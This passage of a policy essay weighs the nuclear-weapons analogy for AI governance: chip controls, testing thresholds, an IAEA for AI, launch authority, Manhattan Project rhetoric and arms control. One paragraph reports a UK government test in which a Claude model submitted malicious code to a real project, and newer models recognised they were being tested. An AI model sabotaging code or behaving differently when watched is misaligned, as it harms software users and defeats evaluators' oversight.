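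Smuggling is consistent with the comparison to uranium. People smuggle things that are scarce and valuable, so it suggests that the controls have some effect. But remote use of chips has no nuclear counterpart, because uranium can't be used over a network. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A government that wants to control compute has to know who is using the chips as well as where they are.

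Dangerous models are also likely to need less compute over time. Barak accepts this part of the bomb comparison. He learned from Rhodes's book that a new technology goes from impossible to inevitable as it gets cheaper. The Manhattan Project cost so much mainly because it was in a hurry, and after the war many countries could have built a bomb for far less, partly because of centrifuges. The Americans gave up on them during the war, but they later proved about 50 times more efficient than other ways of separating uranium. Barak expects AI to get cheaper in the same way, so he thinks a pause would make little difference in the long run and might lead to several countries reaching the same point together.

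He also draws a more hopeful lesson, that people can still choose how to use a technology even if they can't stop it. One of his examples is how few countries have nuclear weapons. That example is hard to reconcile with his view that "what can be built will be built", because many more countries could have built nuclear weapons. They held back for several reasons, but treaties and inspections that kept track of fissile material surely helped. If governments can track chips even half as well, regulation could do more than Barak expects.

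### No single test

The Trinity test showed within seconds that the plutonium bomb worked. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks. They argue that nobody can doubt an explosion, but there is no clear threshold at which an AI system becomes AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model, some prominent commentators thought it was a kind of AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

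Events in 2026 support them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up progress in AI itself. In November the company announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and acting before the evidence is complete is sensible, but it leaves outsiders arguing about a forecast. The scientists at Los Alamos also relied on a forecast when they sent the uranium bomb to Hiroshima untested, but the explosion publicly confirmed it within days.

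Unlike plutonium, AI models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident" (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may just behave better when they recognise a test.

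Barak also objects that AI is much harder to predict than the bomb was. AI researchers can forecast near-term scores on particular tests, but they can't confidently predict what those scores will mean for the world. He complains that people fill this gap with polls of scientists, which make guesses look like measurements.

He is right about the contrast, though the physicists' first estimates were far off. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass. Two years later a British government committee came much closer, predicting that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and yielded about 13,000 tons. However, the plants cost more than 40 times what the committee had expected.

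Even experienced bomb designers could be badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Thermonuclear bombs get much of their power from fusing light atoms. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, turned into fusion fuel much faster than they expected. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and the number of deaths is still disputed. Nielsen points out that in 1946 physicists had also calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded that it wouldn't, and he is glad that the mistake was about lithium instead.

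Castle Bravo shows that nuclear weapons were less predictable than they look in hindsight. The bomb was more powerful than predicted, and the test exposed the mistake immediately. People who test AI rarely get such a clear result. A closer parallel is that a test can itself be dangerous if what is being tested is more powerful than expected. The UK institute says its own test did no harm, but the malicious code still went to a real project.

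Narayanan and Kapoor's second contrast is weaker. They say the bomb had an immediate impact because it helped end the Second World War quickly, while they expect AGI to have no immediate impact. Rhodes told the museum that the bombs "had their influence" on Japan's surrender but were not the decisive issue. He had come to believe that the Soviet Union's entry into the war on 8 August 1945 mattered more, and that the emperor used the bombs as an excuse. If he is right, it took decades to work out how the bombs had affected the surrender, even though everyone could see that they worked.

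## Critics who reject the comparison as a guide to policy

These critics are mostly answering officials and company heads who have used the comparison to propose policies, such as an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate or a second Manhattan Project. Few are answering Rhodes himself, and a reader could accept everything he wrote about the 1940s and still agree with them that the comparison is a poor basis for AI policy.

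### An IAEA for AI

The security researchers Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz think the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the wrong model for governing AI. The agency checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not using them to make bombs. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they recount an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. He called for an international institution to govern AI and gave the IAEA as an example. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have made a similar proposal. So has António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, according to Klyman and Piliero.

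*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports that supporters would like such a body to set safety standards, do its own technical research, carry out inspections and help countries cooperate. Inspections are the hardest of these tasks. The nuclear-policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon explain in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) that the IAEA's core task is to notice in time if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Much of this work is bookkeeping. A country declares what it has, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, and a shortfall is a reason for alarm.

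AI has no equivalent material for inspectors to account for. If someone steals a model, the owner still has it, so nothing would be missing from an inventory, however many copies were circulating. There is also no amount of AI that corresponds to one bomb. Inspectors could still count chips, visit data centres and ask what a company is training, but they would be looking at the equipment and not at the dangerous models themselves.

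Kahn and Horowitz call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Its members supply countries they trust and refuse others, which works only while nobody can get the materials elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz doubt that chips can be controlled this way, because smugglers already move them and Chinese firms may learn to make them. They add that freely available models, though slightly behind the best, may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If so, controls on the most advanced chips would not restrict most of these uses.

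They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even one old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI is more like engines or aircraft carriers, whose value depends on how good they are, so there is no obvious threshold that a treaty could forbid countries to cross. Kahn and Horowitz accept that superintelligence might create one by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

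This exception matters because OpenAI made its proposal in a 2023 post called "Governance of superintelligence". Kahn and Horowitz have a strong case against inspecting AI in general, but a weaker one against inspecting the few projects large enough to produce the most capable models, which is what many supporters of an IAEA for AI want.

They would instead build on institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI, from consumer safety to bank loans and weapons testing. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach suits an AI program that reads X-rays or assesses borrowers better than it suits Anthropic's Mythos, which finds flaws in every major operating system and so belongs to no particular sector. The Food and Drug Administration is also a strict model. Drug companies need its approval before they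 sell a new medicine, and no federal law requires anything similar of AI companies.

Other writers think inspection could work if it followed a different nuclear precedent. Panda and McKeon distinguish the IAEA's work inside countries from arms control, in which governments check one another's compliance with an agreement. Some arms control treaties allow intrusive inspections, while the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty relies on remote monitoring stations. A later article in AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors with access to a company's plans and staff would not have to account for every copy of a file. But both governments would have to let outsiders into firms they consider vital to their security, and Panda and McKeon say that politics, more than technology, has always been the main obstacle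 to verification.

### Who decides to release a model

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that debate about the comparison has neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project as a description of AI development. Command and control means the arrangements for deciding who may use a weapon and for getting the order to the people who carry it out.

Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere in the world, and millions of people could die. The heads of the leading AI companies also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions. In both cases, people have objected to giving one person so much power. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable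 with the current policy, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch.

But a nuclear launch kills people directly and within about half an hour, while a released AI model does its damage later, when other people use it for purposes such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", in which Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Nuclear policy mostly aims to keep a few dangerous things in a few hands, whereas AI companies usually want as many customers as they can get.

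The difference also affects the remedy. An official whose approval is required for a nuclear launch can prevent it by refusing, but if an AI company's board refuses to release a model, a competitor may release something similar a few months later. A rule about who decides would therefore have to cover every company with a comparable model. This fits LaRoche and Panda's view, in their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

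Nuclear power stations are probably a better source of ideas about AI safety than bombs. Hatz describes work on "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation that puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that certain risks are below a preset limit. Other researchers have studied nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance. These ideas could apply to AI whether or not it is a weapon, but someone must be able to estimate the risk, which is difficult when even a model's makers can't fully explain how it works.

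Nuclear weapons have inspired at least one proposal for AI safety. Klyman and Piliero say the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that America would be glad to see its competitors use. An AI lock would have to be much harder to remove than the safeguards on today's open-weight models. Sharing it might also be difficult. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

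### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The following February the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". President Trump and the Energy Department have repeatedly used similar wording, according to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and wants to give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a programme dedicated to racing would take away.

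The label also fits badly. Rhodes had already told Patel that the wartime project was a special case, and officials who use the phrase seem to be invoking its urgency but not its organisation. An official who only tells AI companies to hurry has far less control over them than Groves had over DuPont.

The commission's wording raises another problem. Groves knew what it would mean to acquire a bomb, and his job was largely done once he had some. A government trying to acquire human-level AI may never agree that it has finished, because experts already disagree about which models qualify. It could keep racing for years after building something its own advisers would once have accepted as human-level AI.

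### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls this a misleadingly simple analogy from the early Cold War. People then thought mainly about the immediate effects of a nuclear attack, and the essay blames such all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

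Panda and McKeon similarly warn that people who try to verify limits on AI could fall into the American nuclear planners' habit of preparing for the worst case. Those planners never really lost their fear of a Soviet first strike. Anyone who insists on total security will see an agreement that someone might break as worthless, even if it would make everybody safer.

The Stanford essay proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. The damage would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. According to CISAC, AI is already causing this kind of damage to society: disinformation makes people distrustful, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and mass-produced fake media weaken democratic engagement and the shared sense of what is real. Rhodes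 had mentioned that last worry to Walker.

The correction is useful, but nuclear winter is an odd comparison. It has a sudden cause, a nuclear war, and none of the essay's examples does. It is also no milder a danger than the explosions, since by Doyle's figures most of the deaths in a nuclear war would come after the first day. Something slower, such as pollution, would be a better comparison for the harm from disinformation.

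A government can reject the idea that AI will be like a nuclear strike without assuming that all of AI's harms will be gradual. It might need schools and newspapers to help with disinformation, and a fast technical response to an attack on hospitals or banks.

### The case for arms control

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Cold War precedents are a good guide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a huge new market. He compares the race between the two countries to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only America had the bomb, though he admits this analogy is imperfect.

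Ferguson's argument begins with Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Until then, America would have a powerful tool for attacking computers, one that China lacked. Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, might reasonably fear that America would use it. He might then act first by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson thinks China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave America to decide whether to resist.

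To avoid this, he wants the two countries to negotiate limits on AI and to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. LaRoche and Panda, who doubt the analogy, also see public release as the new problem.

Ferguson's own history makes the treaty look difficult. He says the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with America in the 1970s. He expects China to negotiate sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan and went on to build its own bomb. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Ferguson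 could reply that Xi has more to fear than Stalin had, because Harry Truman showed more restraint than today's American leaders. That fear might lead China to negotiate, or it might lead China to move against Taiwan.

A treaty to stop the spread of models like Mythos would also have to come together far faster than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature 23 years after the Trinity test. Anthropic estimates that other developers will have a comparable model by October 2027 at the latest.

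The nuclear agreements are in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work now that China is becoming a third major nuclear power, and that smaller measures where AI and nuclear weapons meet are more promising. The United States and China are at least talking about AI, which was one of the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

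Klyman and Piliero would limit what countries do with AI rather than who has it. They cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement that restrained how American and Soviet ships behaved near one another. The naval agreement also required each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest similar notice of AI incidents or large training runs. As technology changes, such rules stay useful longer than a list of banned models would. But they offer weaker protection against criminals and terrorists, who don't sign these agreements.

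### How researchers use the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, examined what scholars had learned from the nuclear record. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, including journal articles, reports and policy briefs, that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, technology or strategy. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

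The remaining 43 fall into four groups. Some study the 1940s to see how people tried to control a technology that had barely arrived. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope of keeping a secret lead. A second group deals with strategy and rivalry. Its members mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon. One study in this group found that spending on safety could raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

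The third group considers international institutions, often the IAEA. Most of these works stress the IAEA's limits as a model, including its trouble with enforcement and the lack of shared alarm about AI like the alarm that followed Hiroshima. The last and newest group looks at domestic safety rules. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, perhaps because such rules borrow from the regulation of power stations, aircraft and medicines and don't need rival governments to agree.

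Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of how researchers use the comparison. Researchers draw on it for ideas they can adapt, such as deterrence, and for examples of failure, such as the Baruch Plan. The comparison also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. The critics have a stronger case against copying a nuclear institution, which does require a close likeness.

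The review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because Hatz chose works whose authors had found something in nuclear history to recommend. Making bold ideas respectable can also do harm as well as good. The history that makes international control of AI seem thinkable also makes a crash programme to build superintelligence first seem thinkable, and governments in the 1940s chose the crash programme.

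### Forecast, warning or template

Ferguson treats the comparison partly as a forecast. He expects China to act out of fear of an American monopoly, but this prediction holds only if Chinese leaders see AI as he does. The Stanford essay disputes a different forecast, that the harm will arrive all at once. Kahn and Horowitz mainly reject the comparison as a template for institutions, and their argument depends on whether AI involves anything that governments can control as they control plutonium.

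Gibbons and Hatz expect less from the comparison, drawing warnings from it about giving one person too much power and about treaties that favour one side. Such warnings can be sound even if AI and the bomb have little else in common, but a government can't work out from them what to build instead. Perhaps that is why Panda, who calls the analogy troubled, still draws practical advice from nuclear history. He and McKeon advise people working on AI verification to settle their definitions and do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.
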